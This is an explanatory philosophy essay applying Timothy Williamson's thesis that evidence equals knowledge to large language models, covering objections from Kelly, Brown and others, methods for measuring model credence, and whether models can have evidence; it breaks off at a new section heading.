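# Is a Language Model's Evidence What It Knows? The Thesis That Evidence Equals Knowledge, Applied to Language Models

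## What are evidence and knowledge, and where in a language model could evidence be?

Evidence is whatever bears on whether a claim is true, such as fingerprints on a gun, the results of a drug trial, or a neighbour's report. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief, asks what sort of thing evidence is and what it takes to have it. In *E = K, but what about R?*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson answers that a thinker's total evidence is all the truths that the thinker knows. He first defended this thesis, abbreviated E=K, at length in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000).

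Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer factual questions, quote documents and give percentages for how confident they are in their answers. Anyone who relies on these answers has a practical reason to ask what evidence they are based on. Williamson's own examples are people and animals, so what E=K implies for a language model is derived from his thesis rather than claimed by him.

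### An object, an experience or a proposition

In everyday talk, evidence is a physical object that a forensic expert can seal in a bag or an archaeologist can dig out of the ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) points out that this use differs from what most philosophers have meant by the word. Bertrand Russell tended to think of evidence as sense data, the items a mind is directly aware of at a given moment. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman hold that a person's evidence consists only of their current mental states. On views like these, a detective's evidence is the experience of seeing a bloody knife, or the memory of having seen one, and the knife is only the cause.

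Williamson argues from how evidence is used in reasoning that it consists of propositions. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, something that can be true or false and that can follow the word "that", as in "that the knife is bloody". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* illustrates, a hypothesis can explain that the knife is bloody, but it can't explain a knife. Many philosophers still want to count experiences as evidence too, since a pain in the back seems enough by itself to justify the belief that one's back hurts.

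It also matters who has the evidence. If a knife has lain in a police store for years and no detective has ever examined it, the evidence exists in a sense, but nobody investigating the case has it. Williamson's thesis is about the evidence a particular thinker has, and he holds that this evidence is what the thinker knows.

### Knowledge, and the thesis in both directions

According to E=K, a thinker's evidence is everything the thinker knows and nothing else. This excludes guesses, hunches and mistakes, however convincing they feel. It includes knowledge from any source, not only from special sources such as the senses. Williamson's example is the Holocaust, for which the publicly available evidence consists of all sorts of historical facts. People who learned those facts from books have them as evidence.

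Knowledge in this sense is factive, meaning that one can know only what is true. Williamson (2000), in *A State of Mind*, describes a well-informed citizen who has not yet heard that an assassin has killed Abraham Lincoln. The citizen still reasonably believes that Lincoln is President, and believes that he knows this. Both beliefs are false, but nothing available to him would show it. So a thinker can lack a piece of knowledge, and therefore a piece of evidence, without being in a position to notice.

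Many philosophers have tried to define knowledge as true belief plus something more, usually justification. Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to the standard version in 1963, and philosophers have since found counterexamples to the repaired versions too. Williamson grants that whoever knows something believes it, but denies that knowledge can be defined as belief plus something more. He notes that being red similarly entails being coloured, yet nobody can say what to add to "coloured" to get "red" without using "red" again. In his account, knowing is a mental state in its own right and the most general factive one, so seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained are both ways of knowing.

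Only truths can be known, so all evidence is true on this view. True evidence can still mislead. When someone skilfully frames an innocent woman, the detective may know where the fingerprints were and what the witnesses said, and those truths make the woman's guilt highly probable.

"Probable" here refers to evidential probability, which is the probability of a hypothesis given everything the thinker knows. Computing it requires an initial probability function, which measures how plausible each possibility is before any evidence comes in. In an example of Williamson's, someone draws a whole number at random from 1 to 100, so each number starts with a probability of 1/100. You then learn from a completely reliable device that the number is either 50 or an odd number below 50. That leaves 26 possibilities, 25 of them odd, so the evidential probability that the number is odd is 25/26, about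 0.96. It has that value whether or not you do the calculation, and even if your credence, meaning your actual degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, is still 0.5.

The word "total" matters as well. Suppose the device adds that the number is either 50 or an odd number above 50. This report alone would also give a probability of 25/26 that the number is odd. But the two reports together leave only 50, so the probability that the number is odd falls to zero.

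### How a language model holds and receives information

A language model is a neural network, a very large computation whose results depend on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes a body of text that often contains trillions of words (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). At each point, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). After "To be or not to", a well-trained network puts most of the probability on "be". Whenever the prediction is off, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly so that the actual next token would get a higher probability.

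After training, the developers still have the training data, but the model has only its weights, with no separate store of texts to consult. The weights preserve some passages word for word, though Millière and Buckner note that the capacity for such memorisation is limited.

Further training then turns the network into a usable assistant. Developers fine-tune it by continuing to train it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes rewards based on human preferences from rewards based on checking the answer, as in mathematics or programming. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change the weights.

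Everything else reaches the model as text at the moment of use. Anthropic, which makes Claude, defines the context window in its guide *Context windows* as all the text a model can refer to while it produces a response, including the response itself. The window holds the developer's instructions and the user's messages. It can also hold documents supplied through retrieval-augmented generation, which Anthropic's *Glossary* describes as a technique where software finds relevant passages in an outside collection and passes them to the model along with the question. If the model can use tools, the window also receives their results, such as web search results, the contents of a file or the output of a program. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and each later step can draw on the earlier ones, including their errors.

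Text can also leave the window. When a conversation grows too long, some applications have the model summarise it and replace the original with the summary, losing some detail. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for users, traces everything Claude "knows" either to its weights or to its current context. Under E=K, this use of "knows" is too broad, because weights and windows both contain falsehoods, and nobody can know a falsehood.

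Where among all this could a model's evidence be? Four answers suggest themselves:

- The training data, that is, all the text the network processed while its weights were taking shape.
- The contents of the context window, from the developer's instructions to the model's own earlier output.
- The retrieved documents only, as the part of the window that comes from sources outside the conversation.
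- Only the facts that the model has correctly taken in, by whichever route.

Training data, window contents and retrieved documents are bodies of text, so they are more like the knife in the bag than the proposition that the knife is bloody. If E=K is right, a document is never itself evidence, and the question is which propositions a model comes to know by processing it. The view that a model's evidence is the facts it has correctly taken in fits the thesis best, provided that taking in a fact amounts to knowing it. Not everyone thinks a model can know facts this way. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, find it unclear what evidence would be for a language model.

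### How researchers measure a model's credence

To judge whether a model's confidence fits its evidence, we first have to find out how confident the model is. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) sort the usual methods into three groups and apply each to the proposition that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

The simplest way to measure a model's credence is to ask how confident it is. If it replies that it is 75% confident, the researcher records a credence of 0.75. A second method is repeated sampling. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose the researcher asks 100 times who directed Fight Club. If 95 answers name David Fincher, the model's credence that he directed it is about 0.95. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, it is about 0.4. The third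 method uses token probabilities. The researcher gives the model the sentence "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and records the probability of "True" as the next token.

Hofweber and colleagues turn the token method into a definition. They start with the probability that the model will answer "yes" to "Is it the case that p?", where p is any proposition. Suppose the probabilities for the Fincher question are as follows.

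| Next words | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Other ways of agreeing ("indeed", "sure") | 0.10 |
| "No" | 0.15 |
| Other ways of disagreeing ("never") | 0.05 |
| Replies that do neither, such as declining to discuss it | 0.20 |

Counting "yes" alone gives 0.50, which is too low, because "indeed" expresses agreement just as well. Adding up every form of agreement gives 0.60. That is still too low, since a fifth of the probability goes to replies that avoid the question and so reveal nothing about the model's opinion. The remedy is to leave those replies out and compare agreement only with disagreement:

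cr(p) = assent / (assent + dissent)

Here cr(p) is the credence in p, and the result is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. For practical work, Hofweber and colleagues suggest a shortcut that uses only "yes" and "no". In this example it gives 0.50 / 0.65, or about 0.77.

Hofweber and colleagues don't count some replies as assent. They exclude "I am quite sure that p" because one would like to check whether a model's professions of certainty match its credence, and the check would be worthless if the credence had been calculated from those professions. The formula also doesn't force a model to be consistent. The same model might have a credence of 0.75 in p and 0.35 in not-p, which add up to 1.10. Hofweber and colleagues treat that as a mark against the model's rationality and don't change the definition. They concede that the formula captures only "revealed belief", the opinion that shows in answers.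 It would go wrong for a model able to lie.

A bigger difficulty is that different methods give conflicting results, and sometimes a single method does too. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its mark as right or wrong fixed, and varied the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers also changed, so simply rescaling the scores would not remove the difference. Kim and Kang scored the words of the answer itself rather than a "yes", so their result does not directly test the assent formula. But that formula also depends on a particular wording, so it is probably affected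 too.

A model's stated confidence may also be a poor guide to its credence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the token probabilities of an answer accounted for only 4.9% of the variation in the confidence that the model stated in the same run. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked three small reasoning models to state their confidence in each answer as a number. The numbers clustered at a few high values for both right and wrong answers, and fewer than 5% were below 0.5. Keeling and Street say that even if models do have credences, existing techniques may generally fail to detect them. A statement such as "the model's credence is 0.75" is at least incomplete unless it names the method of measurement. These methods can show how confident a model is, but none of them measures evidential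 probability, which is how confident the model's knowledge would entitle it to be.

### A museum that opened in 1935

Suppose a user asks a model when a small, obscure museum opened, and training left nothing about the museum in the model's weights. The model runs a search, which adds one page to its context window. The page contains the sentence "The museum opened in 1935." The model answers that it opened in 1935.

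In the good case, the page is correct and comes from a sound source, such as a history that the museum's staff wrote from its own records. Both conditions are needed, because a website that invents its dates might get 1935 right by luck, and a reader who trusted it would have a true belief but hardly knowledge. In the bad case, the museum opened in some other year, so the page is false. Suppose the two pages, and everything else in the context window, are identical token for token. The same weights then give the same probability to every possible next token. So the assent formula returns the same credence in both cases, and stated confidence and repeated sampling can differ only by chance.

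These two cases follow a pair that Williamson discusses. In his good case, a thinker sees that there is blood on a knife. In his bad case, there is no bloody knife, and a demon gives her an experience that she cannot tell apart from the real one. He holds that her evidence differs between the two, because only in the good case does she know that there is blood on the knife. If a model can know things and can learn them by reading, E=K implies that its evidence also differs between the museum cases. The model's evidence includes the proposition that the museum opened in 1935 in the good case, but cannot include it in the bad case, because there the proposition is false.

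In the bad case, the model may still have a weaker proposition to fall back on, such as that the page gives 1935 as the museum's opening year. A proposition like this, which remains true despite the deception, is a fallback proposition. It counts as evidence only if the thinker knows it. Williamson is willing to grant that people who take appearances at face value often never form the thought "it appears that there is blood on the knife", and so do not know it. A model that goes straight from the page to the answer "1935" may likewise never form the thought that the page gives that date, and so not know it.

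## Why hold that evidence is exactly what one knows?

Williamson set out the case for E=K in "Knowledge as Evidence" (1997) and then in *Knowledge and Its Limits*. He asks what people use evidence for and what it must be like to serve those uses, rather than collecting the things people call evidence. He doesn't expect the answer to fit every everyday use of the word. He thinks we should choose between theories of evidence much as scientists choose between theories, by asking which explains more and which is simpler. So a critic can't refute E=K just by finding one strange consequence of it, and also has to offer a better theory.

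### Three jobs that only propositions can do

Williamson says we use evidence in three ways. First, we use it to rule out hypotheses. If a detective's evidence includes the proposition that the butler was in Paris all night, she can rule out the hypothesis that he stabbed somebody in London that night, because the two are inconsistent. Second, we infer the hypothesis that best explains our evidence. A doctor infers that a child has measles because measles would best explain the rash and the fever. Third, we assess the probability of a hypothesis conditional on our evidence. Conditional on the report from the number device, the probability that the number was odd was 25/26.

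Physical objects can't do these jobs. A knife is not inconsistent with any hypothesis, although the proposition that the butler's fingerprints are on it may be. Nor is it something that a hypothesis can explain. And the usual definition of conditional probability,

P(h | e) = P(h and e) / P(e),

makes sense only if h and e are things that can be true together. To those who still want to call a knife or an experience evidence, Williamson answers that some proposition about it does the work in each of the three jobs.

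Thomas Kelly (2025), in *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*, doubts this step. Scientists and historians often explain events, such as a particular explosion, and an event isn't a proposition. The argument from probability doesn't settle the matter either, because we can distinguish the evidence from the proposition that reports it and put only the proposition into the formula. For example, when Kelly has a headache, he believes that he does, and the pain itself seems to justify this belief, not information about the pain. Azzouni (2025), in *Use and Mention with Respect to “Know”, “Believe”, “Evidence”, “Justification”, “Hypothesis”, and So On*, objects more broadly that philosophers confuse using words with mentioning them, which lets them think that evidence consists of true propositions.

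In *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson accepts that, on a broad understanding of "evidence", it is natural to count sensations as part of one's evidence that one is getting a cold. But he claims that a theory may refine how the word is used as long as it doesn't change the subject. This first step is therefore partly a decision about what to call evidence, and a reader who thinks that pains justify beliefs has a fair reason to resist it. The objection applies to little beyond sensations, though. Kelly agrees that the evidence for global warming consists of known facts, such as that the oceans have grown warmer.

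### Why evidence must be true, and why one must know it

Suppose false propositions could be evidence, and the detective's evidence included the falsehood that the butler was in Paris. Her evidence would then rule out the true hypothesis that he was the killer. There is also little point in finding the best explanation of something that never happened. And if evidence could be false, one piece might contradict another. The whole body of evidence would then have a probability of zero, and calculating probabilities conditional on it would mean dividing by zero. Truths never contradict each other, so this can't happen if all evidence is true.

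Scientists rely on rough measurements, which are seldom exactly right. Williamson warns against confusing a proposition with the claim that it holds approximately. If a rod is 9.98 cm long, the claim that it is 10 cm long is false, but the claim that it is about 10 cm long is true and can be evidence. Relying on rough measurements therefore need not be a counterexample to the thesis.

Fratantonio (2019), in *Evidential Internalism and Evidential Externalism*, considers an objection from the philosopher James Joyce about a juror. A witness falsely testifies that the defendant was asleep at the time of the murder, and the juror concludes that the defendant is innocent. We would ordinarily say that the juror had evidence for her verdict, but if all evidence is true, that seems to be a mistake. However, it was true that the witness said the defendant was asleep, and the juror could rely on that.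 Williamson treats legal testimony in the same way. If a witness gives Mr Brown a false alibi, the evidence is that she testified to it. Fratantonio also cites experiments by John Turri which indicate that ordinary people's use of the word "evidence" depends largely on truth. So the requirement of truth survives the objection, as long as there is always a true report of this kind to rely on. Kelly's challenge, below, is about cases where there may not be one.

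Truth isn't enough, however, because nobody can reason from a truth they have no access to. Williamson holds that this access is knowledge. In *Knowledge First* (Williamson 2014), he argues that his opponents rely on the same idea without admitting it. He says that philosophers who take evidence to consist of appearances do so because they suppose we know appearances especially well. But he thinks no kind of fact is automatically easy to know. If he is right, a theory of evidence has no privileged kind of fact to start from, and it makes more sense to start from access itself. He thinks knowledge is much the clearest account of that access.

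Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* that a justified true belief is not enough to make a proposition part of your evidence. Suppose you are watching a film of someone drawing balls from a bag and putting each one back. Every draw so far has been red. You believe with good reason that the next one was red too, and it was, but you haven't seen enough draws to know this. Your evidence rules out that the first draw was black, because you saw it, but it doesn't rule out that the next one was. So your evidence doesn't include the proposition that the next draw was red, which you justifiably and truly believe but don't know.

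Williamson adds that if justified true belief were enough for evidence, your evidence would grow in a chain reaction, without your watching any more of the film. Your belief about the next draw would count as evidence and help to justify a belief about the draw after that, which would count as evidence too.

So far this shows only that a proposition must be known to be evidence. To show that everything known is evidence, Williamson says that you can reason from whatever you know, wherever you learned it. In *Evidence and Inference*, Alexander Bird instead characterises evidence as whatever allows us to make inferences that extend our knowledge, and argues that E=K follows.

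E=K also fits how people share evidence. Kelly points out that when all the jurors know that the defendant's fingerprints were on the weapon, they have the same piece of evidence and can discuss it. If evidence consisted of private experiences, the jurors could at most have similar evidence.

### Is everything that one knows evidence?

Zardini (2017), in *K ⊈ E*, whose title means that not all knowledge is evidence, uses the chain reaction to argue against Williamson. The balls show how such an argument can run. Suppose you have watched enough red draws to know, by induction, that the next one was red. If all knowledge is evidence, your evidence now includes one more red draw than you have seen. If the earlier number of red draws was enough for you to know about the next, then surely a larger number is enough for you to know about the one after. That draw also joins your evidence, and the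 process repeats. Eventually you know the colour of the millionth draw, although you stopped the film at the hundredth. Zardini compares the pattern to the sorites, the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

Someone who accepts E=K has to say that at some point in the chain the conclusions stop being known, even if nobody can say exactly where. This is reasonable because the risk of error accumulates. If each new conclusion has an independent 1% risk of being false, the risk that at least one of a hundred conclusions is false is about 63%.

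But evidential probability can't reflect this risk, because under E=K everything that you know has probability 1. If one viewer has watched 550 red draws, and another has watched 500 and come to know about another 50 by inference, the next draw is equally likely to be red on either viewer's evidence. If the first viewer can know its colour and the second can't, something besides evidential probability makes the difference. This probably wouldn't trouble Williamson, who doesn't try to explain knowledge in terms of evidence. Still, the objection weakens E=K somewhat, because the thesis stays consistent only if we accept that the strength of someone's evidence doesn't determine what they can learn from it.

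The red balls are also a case of induction, and Weatherson (2014), in *Probability and Scepticism*, thinks that conclusions reached by induction don't belong in our evidence. He thinks that counting all our knowledge as evidence, including knowledge of the future, stretches the concept too far. Kelly defends E=K here, at least for knowledge reached by inference. Laboratories infer from chemical and biological tests that a defendant's DNA is on a weapon. Nobody observes this, yet it is as good an example of forensic evidence as any. We also have to infer that the oceans have grown warmer, by comparing temperatures at different times. Knowledge of the future sounds odder as evidence, but perhaps not when we look at how people use it. Someone who knows that there will be an eclipse next August can treat that as evidence that hotels along its path will be full.

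According to Weatherson, E=K attracts people because it offers a way out of an argument for scepticism that he traces to David Hume. Let E be the evidence that the barometer is falling, H the conclusion that it will rain, and the "link" the proposition that either E is false or H is true. Suppose that E has a probability of 0.5 at first, and that H has a probability of 0.9 given E. The link is false only if the barometer falls and it doesn't rain, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the link starts at 0.95. When you see the barometer fall, the probability of the link drops to the probability of rain given E, which is 0.9.

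The evidence has made the link less probable, so it is hard to see how you could have learned the link from it. You couldn't have known the link before you had any evidence either, since it might have turned out false. But if you knew that it would rain, you could deduce the link. So it seems that you can't know that it will rain, or anything else that goes beyond your evidence.

Under E=K, one can accept that conclusion without becoming a sceptic. If you know that it will rain, that proposition is part of your evidence, so your knowledge doesn't go beyond your evidence. Weatherson agrees that we have more evidence than Hume supposed, but he wants to keep the idea that our knowledge can go beyond our evidence. He suspects that the best solution is to deny that we should always update by conditionalisation, that is, by moving to our old probabilities conditional on the new evidence. Either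 way, we have to give up something that sounds obvious, so Weatherson's complaint is a real objection to E=K but not a decisive one.

In a reply to his critic Dunn, Williamson considers a related objection, that E=K contradicts the rules of probability. Suppose that conclusion A has a probability of 0.95 given evidence E. If you gain E and no other evidence, the probability of A should now be 0.95. But if you infer A and it becomes part of your evidence, its probability is 1. The contradiction depends on the assumption that E was all you gained. Under E=K, coming to know A adds A to your evidence, so its probability should be calculated given both E and A, which makes it 1. This removes the contradiction but doesn't explain how evidence that made A only 95% probable put you in a position to know it. Williamson doesn't think that probability should have to explain that.

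Jessica Brown's objection is about circularity. On a standard definition, e is evidence for h if h is more probable given e than it is alone. In the example of the device, the proposition that the number is either 50 or an odd number below 50 starts with a probability of 26/100, and given itself it has a probability of 1. So by this definition it is evidence for itself, and so is every piece of evidence that wasn't certain to begin with.

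E=K implies that whatever we know has a probability of 1 on our evidence. Most of what we know rests on reports and observations that don't make it certain, so if it has a probability of 1, that is usually because it counts as evidence for itself. Yet if somebody asks what evidence you have that the train is late, "the train is late" is a useless answer. In *Infallibilism, evidence and pragmatics* (2013), Brown argues that any view with this implication can't explain why the answer is useless, and that we should reject such views.

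Williamson thinks that common sense is a bad judge of such limiting cases. It also resisted counting zero as a number and accepting that an axiom can be a one-line proof of itself. In *Theorizing about evidence* (2022), he adds that most of Brown's objections apply to the standard probabilistic framework and aren't specific to knowledge, and that she offers no developed alternative. Kelp, Carter and Simion make a similar point in *How to be an infallibilist* (2022). A rival theory that counts every justified belief as evidence also has to explain why we can't cite what we know as evidence for itself, since we justifiably believe whatever we know. Diggin (2021), in *Everything Is Self-Evident*, defends the principle that every true proposition is evidence for itself, and suggests that we often do cite a proposition in its own support, only under another description.

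The simplest answer may be that "evidence for" is ambiguous, which Brown discusses in a reply to her critics. Someone who asks for your evidence that a train is late usually wants to know what led you to believe it. The proposition that the train is late isn't what led you to believe it, but it can still be part of what justifies your belief. Given this distinction, Brown's objection seems to count more against an awkward way of speaking than against E=K.

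### Is only knowledge evidence?

Other critics accept that knowledge is evidence but think that we have other evidence too, especially when we are deceived. In a 2005 article, Nico Silins imagined two men, Gary and Barry, who both seem to see two bananas in a bowl and believe they are there. Gary is right. Barry is a brain in a vat, and almost everything he believes about his surroundings is false. The two men share the same non-factive mental states, such as believing or seeming to see, which someone can be in whatever the world is like. Under E=K, only Gary has the evidence that there are two bananas in the bowl. Yet Barry reasons just as well as Gary and has no way to discover that anything is wrong, so many philosophers conclude that the two men have the same evidence.

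One reason for thinking so is that Barry can't tell his situation from Gary's. In *Knowledge First*, Williamson argues that this can't be a good reason in general. Suppose a long series of colour patches runs from red to orange, and you can't tell any patch from its neighbour. If you always had the same justification in situations you can't tell apart, you would have the same justification about the colour of the first patch as about the second, and so on down the series to the last. But you can easily tell the first patch from the last. Someone could reply that justification is the same only when appearances are exactly the same. Williamson then asks why appearances should matter so much, if not because we can't tell the cases apart. He also argues that appearances are not always easy to know. And although Barry has the same evidence as Gary for all he knows, it doesn't follow that he does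 have it.

If Gary has only the evidence that Barry has, then even in the good case his evidence can't include anything about the world outside his head, however good his eyesight. That makes it hard to explain how he knows that there are bananas in the bowl, which Fratantonio counts against the view that the two have the same evidence. Kelly, a critic of E=K, also thinks it is a mistake to say that scientists have no more evidence about glaciers than they would have if a demon deceived them.

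Silins also argues from what we can know from the armchair, that is, without looking. Suppose you can sometimes know from the armchair that your evidence includes some fact about your surroundings, such as that there are bananas in the kitchen. Suppose you also know, through philosophical reflection, that all evidence is true. You could then deduce from the armchair that there are bananas in the kitchen, which is absurd. Fratantonio replies that armchair knowledge of our own evidence is plausible for logic and mathematics but not for facts about our surroundings. She adds that when we seem to have it about our surroundings, we are relying on past experience, so we haven't really worked it out from the armchair. Both replies are reasonable, and the intuition that Gary and Barry have the same evidence is only a weak objection to E=K on its own.

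Comesaña and Kantin's *Is Evidence Knowledge?* (2010) uses the best-known example in the theory of knowledge, rather than brains in vats. In Gettier's story, Smith and Jones apply for the same job. The company president assures Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith knows that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. Almost everyone agrees that his conclusion is a justified true belief but not knowledge. Yet he inferred it from the belief that Jones would get the job, which is false and so not knowledge. If only knowledge is evidence, and only evidence can justify a belief by inference, then Smith's conclusion isn't justified, and the story isn't an example of justified true belief without knowledge.

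One could reply that Smith also knows that the president assured him Jones would get the job, and that this justifies his conclusion. Kantin and Comesaña answer that Williamson would also have to show that Smith's false belief plays no part in justifying it, and they see no reason to think so. Borges (2016), in *E=K and The Gettier Problem*, rejects the reply on the grounds that a belief gets its justification from the reasons that produced it. Smith reasoned from the belief that Jones would get the job, not from the president's assurance.

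Borges's own solution builds on another of Williamson's examples. You look out of the window in winter and see what seems to be snow, but it is foam that a film crew has spread. You don't know that there is snow outside. It is still reasonable for you to believe that there is, because it is very probable on your evidence that you know it. Borges turns this into a rule, in which e is a person S's total evidence and X is a high threshold, such as 0.95:

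it is reasonable for S to believe p if and only if P(S knows p | e) > X

By this rule, Smith's false belief about Jones can be reasonable even though it isn't evidence, and Borges argues that this is the sense in which people in Gettier cases are justified. The answer works as long as the word "justified" has more than one sense, which seems likely. But it requires Smith to know enough other things to make it probable that he knows that Jones will get the job. In Gettier's story, Smith does know a good deal, including that the president told him Jones would get the job. The rule can't make a belief reasonable for a thinker who knows nothing relevant to it.

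### Kelly's challenge

Kelly has developed that case, first in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on evidence and then in his 2025 chapter. He separates two intuitions about a thinker whom a demon has tricked into believing that there is blood on a knife. The first is that she has the same evidence she would have if she really saw the blood, and Kelly is willing to give it up. The second is that her belief is at least better than one adopted on a whim. This intuition is much harder to deny, and it is hard to explain under E=K.

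Williamson's original explanation was that she still knows the fallback proposition that there appears to be blood on the knife. But people rarely form such thoughts. Kelly quotes the philosophers John Pollock and Joseph Cruz, who say that the beliefs we form when we perceive things are almost always about the things themselves. If knowing requires believing and she has no belief about how things appear, then E=K implies that she has no evidence that there is blood on the knife. Her belief then seems no better supported than a whim.

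People might hold beliefs about appearances all the time without noticing. To set that question aside, Kelly imagines two victims of a demon who hold the same false beliefs about the world and revise them in the same sensible way whenever appearances change. One victim also forms beliefs about how things appear, and the other does not. If E=K and the appeal to fallback propositions fully explained how such victims can be rational, only the first victim could be rational. Kelly finds that implausible, since the second victim's beliefs about the world follow the appearances just as closely. He suggests that the best option for a defender of E=K is to deny that knowledge requires belief, so that a person whose beliefs are sensitive enough to appearances counts as knowing how things appear.

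Williamson, by contrast, concedes that the deceived thinker has no evidence that there is blood on the knife. He considers saying that she knows the fallback proposition implicitly, but thinks this far-fetched for a young child who can think about blood and knives but not yet about appearances. He then argues that calling a belief "reasonable" can mean either that the person's evidence supports it or that it comes from good cognitive dispositions, that is, habits of forming beliefs that tend to produce knowledge. The deceived thinker believes what she seems to see, which is how people get ordinary visual knowledge, so she has a good disposition but is in bad circumstances. A person who believes things on a whim has a bad disposition. The two beliefs therefore differ, as Kelly says they must, but they differ in the dispositions behind them and not in the evidence.

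Williamson has reasons for this distinction besides answering Kelly, since the two kinds of assessment also differ in other cases. He borrows Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's idea of "unreasonable knowledge", where a bad disposition luckily produces knowledge in favourable circumstances. He also describes a man who, when choosing among job applicants, reads the CVs of candidates of his preferred race and gender much more closely than the others. The man may know everything he believes, and his evidence may really favour the candidate he picks, but the way he gathered it is wrong.

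Good dispositions must do more than avoid mistakes, because anyone could avoid mistakes by believing nothing. Williamson thinks believing nothing would be a defect, since animals need knowledge of their surroundings to survive. A good cognitive system has to be open to gaining knowledge, which also leaves it open to deception. Its threshold for belief can be so high that it learns too little, or so low that it forms too many beliefs that aren't knowledge. A thinker who refused to believe her eyes in the bad case would also refuse to believe them in the good case.

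Kelly calls this answer a step in the wrong direction. He compares the demon to a murderer who frames a butler by planting his fingerprints and DNA. The plan works because the investigators respond rationally to evidence about this crime, not just because they have good habits in general. The demon, he says, does the same thing on a larger scale, so the demon's victims must have misleading evidence too. But the investigators, like the detective in Williamson's own example of a framed woman, know truths that make an innocent person's guilt probable. A demon's victim who never thinks about appearances may have no such truths to go on. Kelly and Williamson disagree about whether what she does have counts as evidence.

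Kelly's challenge is still the most serious one for E=K. Williamson's answer is consistent, but it gives up the attractive idea that a rational belief is one that fits the thinker's evidence. A reader who is sure of that idea, and sure that the deceived thinker is rational, should conclude that some evidence isn't knowledge. Kelly himself concludes this and would count experiences as evidence alongside knowledge, though he says he would choose Williamson's theory if he had to pick an existing one.

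The disagreement matters for the example of the museum that supposedly opened in 1935. On Williamson's account, if the model goes straight from the page to its answer in the bad case, the page gives it no evidence. Any credit the answer deserves comes from the model's disposition to trust such pages, and whether that disposition is good depends on how often it leads to knowledge.

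## Can a language model have evidence at all?

Under E=K, a language model can have evidence if and only if it can know something. Hofweber and colleagues (last revised November 2025), who approach the issue without E=K, find it unclear what evidence could be for a language model. They conclude that the rules for responding to evidence don't yet apply to many present models.

### Perception, communication and changes to the weights

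The rule Hofweber and colleagues have in mind is conditionalisation, which they call Bayesian updating. It makes sense only for a thinker that receives evidence. They say that people get evidence by observing the world or by learning from others in communication, whereas a language model by itself can't perceive anything. Even a model trained on comic books as well as text wouldn't see, because the pictures wouldn't connect it to the world in the right way.

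Developers can still change a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it, or by editing its weights directly to correct a false belief. Hofweber and colleagues regard this as an outside modification, not as the model's own response to reasons.

They still think models can be criticized in some ways. They distinguish an irrational person, who breaks the norms of rationality, from an arational toaster, to which the norms don't apply. In their view, norms of consistency already apply to a model that developers have fine-tuned for truthfulness. However it came by its beliefs, it shouldn't believe both that Paris is in France and that Paris isn't. But they think a norm about how its beliefs should change in light of evidence doesn't apply yet.

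Someone who accepts E=K should reject the claim that evidence has to come from perception or communication. A mathematician who proves a theorem gains knowledge, and therefore evidence, without observing anything or listening to anyone. A model's lack of perception would rule out evidence only if it also ruled out knowledge. Even if evidence did have to come from perception or communication, Hofweber and colleagues argue only that models lack perception. They don't explain why a prompt, which is how people normally tell models things, isn't communication.

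*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) argues that a model can learn facts by being told them. In its example, a user tells ChatGPT that a bag holds 999 large red marbles and one small blue marble, and that he has drawn one at random. ChatGPT is 99.9% confident that the marble is red. The user then adds that the marble is small, and ChatGPT's confidence that it is red falls to 0%. Conditionalisation requires this change, because the only small marble is blue.

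One might object that the model never encounters a fact about marbles, only more text, which it continues differently. Cappelen and Dever answer that people's contact with the world is also mediated, by their sense organs. Another objection is that a model can't go and look to check what people tell it. Cappelen and Dever reply that someone who doubts one report can get further reports, and that these needn't come from several kinds of source.

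These replies show that text can connect a model to facts, but telling somebody something also requires the speaker to assert it and the hearer to understand the assertion. Under E=K, the hearer gains what was said as evidence only by coming to know it, so it has to be true. If the user made up the bag of marbles, ChatGPT didn't learn that the marble was small, however well it did the arithmetic. At most it learned that the user had said so.

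Experiments can partly settle whether a model understands an assertion as an assertion. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that the sentences in a long context may strengthen a hypothesis, weaken it or report evidence about it. A hearer who understands them should react differently to "the marble is small", "someone says that the marble is small" and "in this story, the marble is small". If a model changed its confidence in the hypothesis by the same amount each time, we would have good reason to deny that anyone had told it anything. A model that starts at 100% can't become more confident, so researchers can't measure whether a supporting sentence influenced it.

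The claim that weight changes come from outside is most plausible for direct editing, which resembles a surgeon implanting a belief in a patient. But a lesson also changes a pupil's brain from outside. It differs from the surgery because the pupil understands what the teacher says and believes it for that reason. Cappelen and Dever agree that early training isn't like a lesson, since a network that doesn't yet understand English can't learn anything by being told it in English.

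Even so, this doesn't show that a model has no evidence. In the marble example, the weights don't change. The new sentence enters the context window, and the model's own processing of it lowers the model's confidence. Hofweber and colleagues discuss only fine-tuning and editing, so their argument doesn't cover this kind of change. E=K also doesn't require a thinker to have acquired knowledge by weighing reasons. People know many things that they picked up as small children, and under E=K all of this is evidence for them now. So how training changes a model may matter for whether training is rational updating, without settling whether the model knows anything afterwards.

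### From answering to knowing

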